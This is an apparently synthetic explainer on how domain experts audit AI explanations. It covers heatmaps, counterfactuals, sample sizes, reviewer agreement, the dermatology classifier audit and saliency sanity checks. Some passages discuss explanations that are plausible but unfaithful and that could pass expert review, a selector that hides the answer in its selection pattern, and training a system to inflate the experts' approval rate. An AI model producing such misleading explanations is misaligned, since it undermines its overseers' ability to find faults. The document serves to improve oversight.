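# Expert Audits of AI Explanations and How Their Findings Change Deployed Systems

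## What expert audits of AI explanations look at

An expert audit of AI explanations is a planned, recurring review in which subject experts examine a sample of a model's outputs and the accompanying explanations. An explanation is any account of why the model produced an output, whether the system gives it or a separate method computes it. It may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a list of factors beside a fraud alert or a paragraph of text. Reviewers record each fault they notice, with the cases that show it, as a finding. Engineers can then use the findings to change the model or how the explanations are produced.

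In a hypothetical but realistic case, a hospital runs a classifier that takes a photograph of a skin lesion and returns the probability of melanoma, a skin cancer. With each result, the software displays a heatmap that colours the areas of the photograph that contributed most to the score. Every quarter, a few dermatologists review a sample of results and heatmaps. The classifier sometimes relies on the ruler that lies beside the lesion in some photographs, because rulers appeared more often next to melanomas than next to harmless moles in the training images. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, is called a shortcut.

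Commercial products have the same weakness. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) digitally added six different scale bars to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, then tested a market-approved classifier on them. Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. Detection of melanomas did not change significantly, so a hospital that counted only missed cancers would not have noticed the problem. An earlier study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), found a similar effect from the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The ink reduced the share of moles correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%, and cropping it out raised the share to 97.2%.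 Heatmaps in that study linked the ink to the false alarms.

### Kinds of explanation

The hospital's heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute such scores for text, and they have counterparts for images. Some methods delete, mask or replace one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. The Shapley method averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts.

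Heatmaps show which part of an image influenced a model, but they show much less clearly which feature of that part mattered. A red patch over a mole may reflect its colour, border or texture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, call heatmaps the de facto standard for image models but consider them a poor fit for dermatology, where the relevant features overlap or spread across the whole picture. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* makes much the same criticism of heatmaps for tissue slides.

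Concept-based explanations use the terms of the field instead of pixels, and engineers can build them into the model. The melanoma classifier in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* predicts which of the characteristics that dermatologists look for are present and returns "melanoma" if it detects at least two, so the reasons on the screen determine the diagnosis. A later version, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, so it can also learn from images that nobody has annotated. It generalises better, but an auditor should know that the diagnosis no longer follows from the listed characteristics by rule.

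Engineers can also look for a concept inside a network that they did not design around it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the usual procedure. Take images with rulers and images without, and record for each image *x* the activations *a*(*x*) of one layer of the network, a long list of numbers. A linear classifier that separates the two groups supplies a direction *h* in the space of activations, and the score

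*s*(*x*) = *h*ᵀ*a*(*x*)

measures how strongly the ruler registers in that layer. A high score does not yet mean that the diagnosis depends on the ruler. The fitted direction may also be off, because other things that vary between the two groups of images can distort it.

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that makes the model give a different output. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models to produce such images for five dermatology classifiers. Each generative model makes realistic changes to a photograph that push a classifier's output across the decision threshold, while otherwise keeping the photograph close to the original. One photograph yields a "benign" version and a "malignant" one, and any difference between them is a possible reason for the classifier's output. In the hospital's case, the malignant version might have tick marks along its edge while the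 mole stays the same.

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. A self-explanation is the model's own statement of its reasons for an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before the answer. The model generates both through the same process as the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this process gives the model no separate access to information about how the answer arose, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer.

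The kind of explanation an audit examines affects which faults it can find. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The networks had learned to use the lead letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so the letter appears larger beside a younger child's hand, and its relative size indicates the child's age. Visualisations of the networks' internal concepts revealed this shortcut, but an automatic search for clusters of unusual feature attributions did not.

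### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language processing, complain that researchers often conflate the two.

Suppose the hospital's classifier flags a harmless mole because of the ruler in the photo. A heatmap that highlights the ruler is faithful because it shows what drove the score, even though no dermatologist would accept a ruler as grounds for suspecting melanoma. If the heatmap highlighted the mole's uneven border instead, the same dermatologist would find it sensible, but the border had little to do with the score. The faithful heatmap is more useful in the quarterly review because it exposes the classifier's reliance on the ruler.

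Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it always omits some of what the model computed, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one. They would prefer measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had made a related distinction between two strategies for designing explanations. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the model as closely as the chosen format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Designers can do this in good faith, for example by fitting a decision tree forty levels deep to a model's behaviour and then cutting it to ten levels so that a person can read it. Limiting a heatmap to its strongest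 region is also a persuasive step, and it may remove a fainter patch over the ruler.

Herman's worry concerns what happens when people grade the results. Users trust and understand models that match their expectations. Where those expectations are wrong, human ratings will at some point reward an explanation for agreeing with the user's mistake. One of Herman's proposals is to write the user's influence into the design objective as a separate term:

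*C* · Σᵢ (*y*_user(*x*ᵢ) − *ŷ*_expl(*x*ᵢ))²

Here *y*_user(*x*ᵢ) is the output the user expects for case *i*, *ŷ*_expl(*x*ᵢ) is the output that follows from the explanation, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is the user's tendency to trust their own judgement over the explanation. The term shrinks as the explanation agrees more with the user, so a designer can at least see how much that agreement counts. Herman did not test any of this, and concedes that collecting what users know is expensive and that the result will be incomplete.

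Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning. The judge may act on it, with legal consequences. An implausible explanation would at least have raised questions. In the hospital, a heatmap that always highlighted the mole could pass every quarterly review while the ruler kept causing false alarms.

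Jacovi and Goldberg grant that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system works. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and want human decision-makers to weigh language models' self-explanations as arguments, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This last point matters more for an audit, since engineers who repair a model based on a wrong explanation will repair the wrong thing.

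Even a faithful explanation can mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector can encode the answer in the pattern of the selection, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other. When the researchers gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words, it reached 62.8% accuracy on a two-class sentiment task where guessing yields 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the design rules it out. If the predictors did use it, a reviewer who read the selected words for their meaning could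 misunderstand how those words affected the prediction.

### The audit loop and the experts' part in it

An audit that leads to changes has four steps: reviewing a sample, diagnosing the fault, correcting the model or the explanation, and testing again. In the hospital, the dermatologists notice a dozen heatmaps with bright spots on the ruler. The engineers then test the model itself to find out whether the classifier uses the ruler or the heatmap method puts the spots in the wrong place. They correct whichever is at fault and try the system on photographs with and without rulers. The next quarterly review starts from the corrected version.

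*Reveal to Revise* sets out a similar cycle for research use, but without a branch for faulty explanations. Pahde and colleagues took one skin-lesion network through three rounds of correction, first for ink markings, then band-aids, then rulers. In images with a ruler, the share of heatmap relevance that fell on the ruler dropped from 24.2% at the start to 8.5% after the third round. Accuracy on test images with rulers pasted in rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, while accuracy on the original test images hardly changed (80.1% before, 79.9% after). The correction penalised the network's attention to rulers, so the fall in relevance is unsurprising. The three-point gain in accuracy is stronger evidence, though the gain is modest.

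Much of this cycle ran automatically, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fault, and that takes knowledge of the field. Ink on the skin has a medical meaning because a dermatologist put it there, but it does not make a lesion malignant. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson of flawed reasoning that a doctor would spot. *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Stanford HAI's account of the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, reports that some classifiers used the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior co-author of the audit, suggests that the melanomas in the training data may by chance have come from hairy skin. An engineer without medical training might not have known whether hair was a legitimate clue.

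Experts cannot see whether the model used the reasons given in its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness. The same limit applies to the approval rate, the share of reviewed explanations that experts accept, and it becomes more serious if anyone trains a system to raise that rate.

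The dermatology audit partly avoided this problem by dividing the work. DeGrave and colleagues kept only pairs of counterfactual images that the classifier placed on opposite sides of its threshold. Two dermatologists then named the differences between the images, such as darker pigment or background skin texture, without having to guess whether the classifier had responded to the change. Some guesswork remained because a pair could differ in several ways, and a change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice could still change the classifier's output substantially.

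## How experts review a sample of explanations

### Drawing the sample

Developers of medical AI have often published only a handful of explanations to show that a model works sensibly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) cites teams that built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays and reported one to three heatmaps each. If a fault affects 2% of cases, three randomly chosen heatmaps have about a 6% chance of including it.

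How many cases an audit needs depends on how rare a fault it should catch. When a fault affects a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random cases all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once sets this expression to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If a fault occurs in 2% of cases, an auditor needs a sample of 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One sighting may not be enough, since an explanation might highlight a ruler once by accident. For the same chance of seeing the fault at least three times, the auditor needs 313 cases.

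The same expression applies when reviewers find no faults in a sample. If a fault affected 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only 4.9% of the time. Dermatologists who don't find the fault in 300 random cases can therefore be 95% confident that it affects less than about 1% of cases. This conclusion applies only to the kind of cases they sampled, because a new camera or a different group of patients can change the rate.

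Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise the fault every time it appears. If a dermatologist notices it only half the time, a 2% fault is as hard to find as a 1% fault, and the audit needs 299 cases. Adding a second dermatologist who also notices half, independently of the first, reduces that to 199. In practice, two people with the same training will often miss the same subtle things, so the reduction will be smaller.

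Random sampling works poorly for faults concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of the hospital's photographs come from a new camera, and the heatmaps are wrong in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The overall error rate is 1%, so a random sample needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of including a wrong heatmap, while a sample from the new camera needs only 14. An audit therefore adds extra cases from groups that staff have reason to worry about, such as patients with dark skin or rare diagnoses. It also adds known errors, such as moles that the classifier flagged but a biopsy showed to be benign. The audit still needs the random sample, because a fault that nobody suspects may lie outside these groups.

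Extra cases from one group distort the overall fault rate unless the auditor weights them. Suppose reviewers find 8 faults in 40 photographs from the new camera and 2 faults in 200 random photographs from the other cameras. Pooling the two groups gives 10 in 240, or 4.2%. If the new camera takes 5% of the hospital's photographs, weighting each group by its share gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 2%.

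### Questions and blinding

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical AI, recommends measuring plausibility and fidelity (faithfulness) separately. It also includes usefulness as a criterion. For a model that rates breast density, a clinically relevant heatmap would mark the dense tissue in the mammogram, and an interpretable one would let a radiologist without AI training extract that information. Reviewers can rate all of these qualities except faithfulness, which they cannot see in the explanation.

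Even competent reviewers can interpret the same question differently, so its wording matters. If a heatmap highlights the ruler in a skin image and a form asks whether the reviewer accepts the explanation, one dermatologist may reject it because a ruler is no reason to suspect melanoma. Another may accept it because it plainly shows what the classifier did wrong. It is safer to ask reviewers first what the heatmap marks, and then whether that feature would affect their own diagnosis. An engineer can do much more with "bright area on the ruler, medically irrelevant" than with a bare rejection.

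Blinding means hiding information that could sway the reviewers. In the hospital, the form should hide which version of the classifier produced a heatmap and what the other reviewer wrote. At first it should also hide the biopsy result, because a dermatologist who knows that the classifier was right may judge its heatmap more favorably. Showing cases in random order keeps reviewers' fatigue from affecting one group of cases more than another. Auditors can also repeat a few cases to check whether reviewers are paying attention. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a study that did this with four duplicate samples and compared the annotators' scores for each pair.

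### Agreement between reviewers

If two experts review every case independently, the auditor can measure how much the result depends on the reviewer. For example, dermatologists A and B might each reject 20 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 84.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement on 84% of cases sounds high, but two people who rejected 20% at random would also agree often. They would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for agreement expected by chance,

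κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These dermatologists achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa depends on how common rejections are, so it is hard to compare from one quarter to the next. If each dermatologist rejected only 5 of 100 explanations and they agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.37, lower than before despite the higher raw agreement. An auditor should therefore report the whole table, which also shows how much the approval rate depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Of the 100 explanations in the table, 28 were rejected by at least one dermatologist and 12 by both, so the approval rate is 72% if one rejection is enough to fail an explanation and 88% if both must reject it.

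Experts can agree far less than this. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared 50 pairs of written explanations, choosing the better one in each pair or calling a tie. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.04 for the quality of the medical concepts, 0.18 for how well a clinician could act on the explanation, and −0.06 for faithfulness. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie, while another called no ties and split the pairs 21 to 29. Both patterns are what one would expect if the clinicians had no way to tell which explanation was more faithful.

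The researchers attribute the low agreement to small differences between the explanations and to reviewers' personal habits in calling ties. They rely instead on overall preferences, which were clearer. On medical concepts, the majority favoured the same kind of explanation in 39 of 50 pairs. Such a count can show which of two methods clinicians prefer, but an audit has to identify particular cases, and with agreement this low, another reviewer would have identified different ones.

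Fine rating scales themselves cause some disagreement. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated the outputs of an emergency triage tool for patients, rather than explanations of those outputs. They scored thirteen qualities on a scale from 1 to 6. Before they settled their differences, their scores were identical 48.7% of the time and within one point 88.8% of the time. Exact agreement was 90% on medical jargon but only 25% on the accuracy of the diagnosis, where clinical expertise should count most.

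The two reviewers can discuss the cases they disagree on, and a third expert can decide any that remain disputed. The original verdicts should be kept, because a kappa computed after the discussion no longer measures independent judgement. Some disputes don't need to be settled and should be reported to the engineers as contested, for example when two competent dermatologists still differ over whether brown spots near a mole are relevant.

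### Criteria that shift during the review

Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs as good or bad. In the standard task, the model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and participants also reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two twice graded an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad.

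Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria in order to grade, but they work out those criteria by grading, so nobody can fix them completely in advance. The study observed nine software practitioners grading outputs, which is weak evidence about how doctors grade explanations. But a dermatologist might similarly accept the first explanation with a bright patch on a hair and reject the tenth.

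One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Reviewers can start an audit by grading a practice batch of that size, then write down their criteria and grade the batch again. Changes in the reviewers' standards between audits are harder to notice. When the approval rate rises from one quarter to the next, the classifier may have improved or the dermatologists may have become more lenient. Mixing some of last quarter's cases, unmarked, with the new ones helps show which happened.

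### The dermatology audit of five classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues followed most of these steps in their audit of five melanoma classifiers, published after peer review as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps for the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of an academic model that later received European approval. The fifth is modeled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition, but uses 3 networks instead of 90. Developers of other prominent classifiers declined to share their models.

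DeGrave writes in his dissertation that the team tried three heatmap methods before turning to pairs of "benign" and "malignant" counterfactuals. For each of the five classifiers, they trained two generative models, one for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device. The two dermatologists discarded pictures with visible artefacts, and either could veto an image. The team kept only images that gave usable pairs for all five classifiers, which left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. This made the classifiers comparable, but it also means the images were not a random sample of what doctors see in a clinic.

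For each pair, the dermatologists said which image looked more like melanoma, then noted every attribute that differed and in which direction. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of preset attributes for the remaining pairs and kept a free-text field for anything new. The software shuffled pairs from different classifiers together and randomised which version appeared on the left. The team averaged the attribute tallies over both dermatologists without forcing a consensus.

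| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Usually towards malignant, most prominent in the competition model | Specific sign of melanoma |
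| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | Doubtful; may hint at the part of the body |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful; may hint at age or the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction differs between classifiers | Almost certainly spurious; lighting or colour balance |
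| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on photographs | Lighting or skin tone |

All five classifiers relied most on the lesion's pigment, as a dermatologist might hope. Some of the resulting errors were reasonable. For example, Scanoma flagged one harmless lesion for its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team would also have biopsied it. Reliance on a pink tint is harder to justify. When the researchers tinted 20,260 dermoscopic images to check this finding, pinker images made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' notes.

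Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in ordinary photographs. It was most prominent in the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images do not show whether the skin tone is darker or the lighting is dimmer. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because camera makers often tune colours for light skin, so even a classifier that reacts to lighting may treat dark-skinned patients differently.

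A dermatologist took about 30 minutes to review a set of 20 pairs. With 192 images and five classifiers, each dermatologist had 960 pairs to review, which comes to about 24 hours of work, not counting the screening. Each generative model took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, so the ten together used between ten weeks and ten months of computing time. A hospital could spare the doctors' time once a quarter, but retraining the generative models for each new version of a classifier might be the greater obstacle.

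The audit has limits that a larger budget would not remove. Both dermatologists were co-authors. Blinding kept them from favouring a particular classifier, but they knew what kind of faults the project was meant to find. How often they noted an attribute also depends partly on how visible it is, so the frequencies are not a ranking of the attributes' influence on a classifier.

There is no public sign that the audit changed a product. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, told Stanford HAI that such findings "would give developers the chance to correct the problem". Neither that article nor *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, mentions a developer correcting a problem the audit found. The team worked from outside the companies, extracting the two apps' models from publicly available installation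 files. ModelDerm's developers withheld their latest version because of commercial plans, so the audit cannot show whether that version has the same faults.

### How far reviewers' judgement can be trusted

Of the five classifiers, Scanoma most closely matched the dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked more malignant, but others were more accurate at diagnosis. A model whose judgments match those of experts is not necessarily better, though experts may still be inclined to approve of it.

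People also tend to believe a prediction once they see an explanation for it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods with 950 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Two of the methods produce heatmaps, and two match parts of a picture to parts of training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. For pictures of birds, the share was 53.6% to 67.2% depending on the method, not far below the 66.0% to 75.6% for correct predictions.

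In another task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, they picked the right bird 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a version with everyday objects, accuracy dropped slightly when participants also saw the true label. The researchers suspect that the label drew people towards heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, which is one more reason to hide the correct answer at first.

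The 60% figure does not apply directly to expert audits. Kim and colleagues chose bird species because most people cannot tell them apart, so participants had to rely on the explanations. A dermatologist knows what a suspicious mole looks like and should catch more errors. Kim and colleagues call for studies with domain experts. Their results are more useful for designing the review. Reviewers tend to agree with a single explanation, whereas several alternatives side by side let them compare, as the paired images did in the dermatology audit.

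Satisfaction ratings may not distinguish good explanations from empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers practise chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group received actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations. Participants then solved test puzzles without help and rated their experience.

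The experiment did not support the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. Satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups given actionable explanations, placebic explanations and no explanations (*p* = 0.851). Participants also did not rate the actionable explanations as significantly more informative than the placebic ones. The actionable and placebic groups differed significantly only on the test puzzles, where they averaged 0.129 and 0.102 on a score that rewarded speed and few moves. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, too close to the actionable group for a clear result.

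With about 30 people per group, the survey could have missed real differences in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues also suspect that the interface irritated people, because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that a satisfaction survey missed a difference in quality that a performance test detected. An audit can use a similar performance test by asking dermatologists to predict from a heatmap how the classifier will respond to a slightly altered photograph, and then checking the prediction.

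Studies with medical specialists are fewer and much smaller. For *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025), Storås, Dreyer and colleagues surveyed five experienced gastroenterologists. The questionnaire included several kinds of explanation for a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. Four of the five were positive about receiving explanations, but they disagreed about which kind, and one wanted none during a procedure. Most asked for a single, simple explanation. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not ready for clinical use but could help developers.

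The apparent contradiction in that conclusion arises because a doctor performing an endoscopy and an engineer looking for faults need different things. The doctors found maps that grouped similar predictions hard to read and unsuited to the clinic. Yet on one of these maps they noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate cluster. One doctor added that such software often mistakes a polyp for several different ones when its appearance changes during a procedure. An auditor who asked only whether the doctors liked the map would have missed these observations.

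Fewer of the experts liked the method that exposed a shortcut than the one that missed it. Three of the five liked a method that scores how much a concept matters to the network across a whole class of images, and one valued it for showing whether the model attends to the right patterns. Only two liked a method that draws a separate heatmap for each concept, which several found too complicated. Surgical instruments had insignificant scores under the first method, but the heatmaps suggested that the network treated an instrument as a sign of a normal image. When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on the abnormal ones fell from 94.3% to 78.3%.

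## Telling a faulty model from a faulty explanation

### Three faults behind one rejection

Suppose the hospital's dermatologists reject a dozen heatmaps because the bright area lies on the skin beside the mole. The classifier may have responded to that skin, perhaps because of the lighting, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the model is at fault. The classifier may instead have responded to the mole, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Or the dermatologists may be wrong that the surrounding skin is irrelevant. Deep grooves in the skin can indicate an older patient, and melanoma is more common in older people.

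Each fault needs a different repair. If the classifier responds to lighting, engineers have to correct the classifier. If the heatmap is wrong, they should correct or replace the heatmap method, since retraining a sound classifier could make it worse. If the dermatologists are wrong, the system can stay as it is, but the review criteria should change.

Examining a heatmap more closely will not show whether the model or the explanation is faulty. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) make this point in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three of them offered only hand-picked examples as evidence that its method worked.

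Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed an example in which the correct explanation was known. Their classifier of handwritten digits was simple enough that they could read each pixel's contribution from the weights. They then altered the weights so that the top-left corner pixel contributed most to the score of every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of explanations whose strongest pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0%. A reviewer would have rejected all of the new explanations, although they were correct. The reviewer would also have been wrong to report the corner pixel as a shortcut, because it raised all ten scores equally and so never affected which digit the classifier predicted.

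It therefore makes sense to test the model first and examine the heatmap method only if the model does not seem to use the highlighted feature.

| When engineers change the feature | Next check | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Experts find no medical reason for the feature to matter, or it fails to predict the diagnosis elsewhere | Model | Correct the model |
| Output changes | Feature predicts the diagnosis elsewhere, for a medical reason | Expert's expectation | Revise the review criteria |
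| Output stays the same | Heatmap method fails with random weights or planted faults | Explanation | Correct or replace the method |
| Output stays the same | Heatmap method passes both | Unclear | Look for a second feature that could stand in for the first |

To check the dermatologists' view, engineers can test whether the feature predicts biopsy results in photographs from other hospitals. But data alone cannot settle the question, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Rulers may therefore predict melanoma in other hospitals too, even though a classifier that uses them is only copying the doctors' suspicion. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) likewise holds that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

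### Changing the input

An input test changes the feature that an explanation names, or one it omits, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, define it with pairs of inputs that are identical except for one feature. If *h*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, the model's sensitivity to the feature is the share of all such pairs with different outputs:

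*s* = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*′))

An auditor can estimate this by trying random pairs. If at least 2% of pairs have different outputs, 149 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding one, by the same arithmetic as for sampling explanations. Counterfactuals can reduce the work. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, Yadav and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough. The counterfactual is the nearest input with a different output, and it differs from the original in exactly the features with nonzero weight. The proof does not cover deep networks such as the skin classifier, and it assumes the model's owner answers truthfully.

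For a suspected shortcut, the direction in which the prediction changes also matters. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) start with inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the suspected class. They add the feature and count how many inputs move into that class. Suppose the hospital adds a ruler to 200 photographs that the classifier called benign, and it now calls 60 of them "melanoma". The score is 60/200, or 0.30. Engineers should also repeat the test with a plain grey strip of the same size in place of the ruler. If 55 photographs then change to "melanoma", the classifier is reacting to any foreign object, or to the editing itself.

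An input test can be misleading if it changes the input crudely. A common test of heatmaps masks pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model's performance falls. When Wang and Wang tried this on a standard image network, masking pixels in random order reduced performance more than following Grad-CAM's ranking. A random map would therefore have scored better than Grad-CAM, although it contains no information about the network. This is probably because masking scattered pixels disrupts the whole image, while Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels lie close together.

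The same problem arises with text. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared two ways of changing a sentence for a language model choosing between two answers. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the words left it without a clear answer. Replacing words with sensible alternatives switched it from one answer to the other, which showed that those words mattered. Realistic changes, like the counterfactual photographs that DeGrave and colleagues generated, are therefore safer tests than masks or noise.

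A model may use a feature even if removing that feature leaves its output unchanged. If a photograph contains both a ruler and surgical ink, the classifier may still label the mole malignant when only the ruler is removed. Engineers should remove both and record the probability of malignancy as well as the diagnosis, since a drop from 95% to 60% may not change the diagnosis.

People can also change only the features they can perceive. Wang and Wang altered test images too slightly for people to notice, and an untrained network's accuracy on them rose from about 0.1% to 99.96%. The changes were artificial patterns designed for that network, but they show how strongly a network can respond to something no dermatologist would think to test.

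### Randomising the model's weights

If the output does not respond to the highlighted feature, the next thing to check is the heatmap method. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same after all the weights are replaced does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone find a fault in the network.

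The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps throughout. Its crisp pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph and needs no trained model. A dermatologist might like such a heatmap because it outlines the mole neatly.

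Comparing heatmaps by eye is risky. After the researchers randomised several layers, heatmaps from integrated gradients, another common method, still showed the outline of the bird in the test image. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a part of the image raises or lowers the output, bore almost no relation to the original signs. Engineers should therefore compare heatmaps numerically and keep the signs in the comparison.

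Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess the labels of new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, an explanation that looks sensible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

A saliency method can fail the randomisation test because of the pictures the testers chose. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if an image contains a single object, both a trained and an untrained network may respond to it. Similar heatmaps from the two networks would then be weak evidence that the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to one of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted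 only the relevant photograph when applied to the trained network but highlighted both when applied to the untrained one, so it passed on this task after failing on ordinary images.
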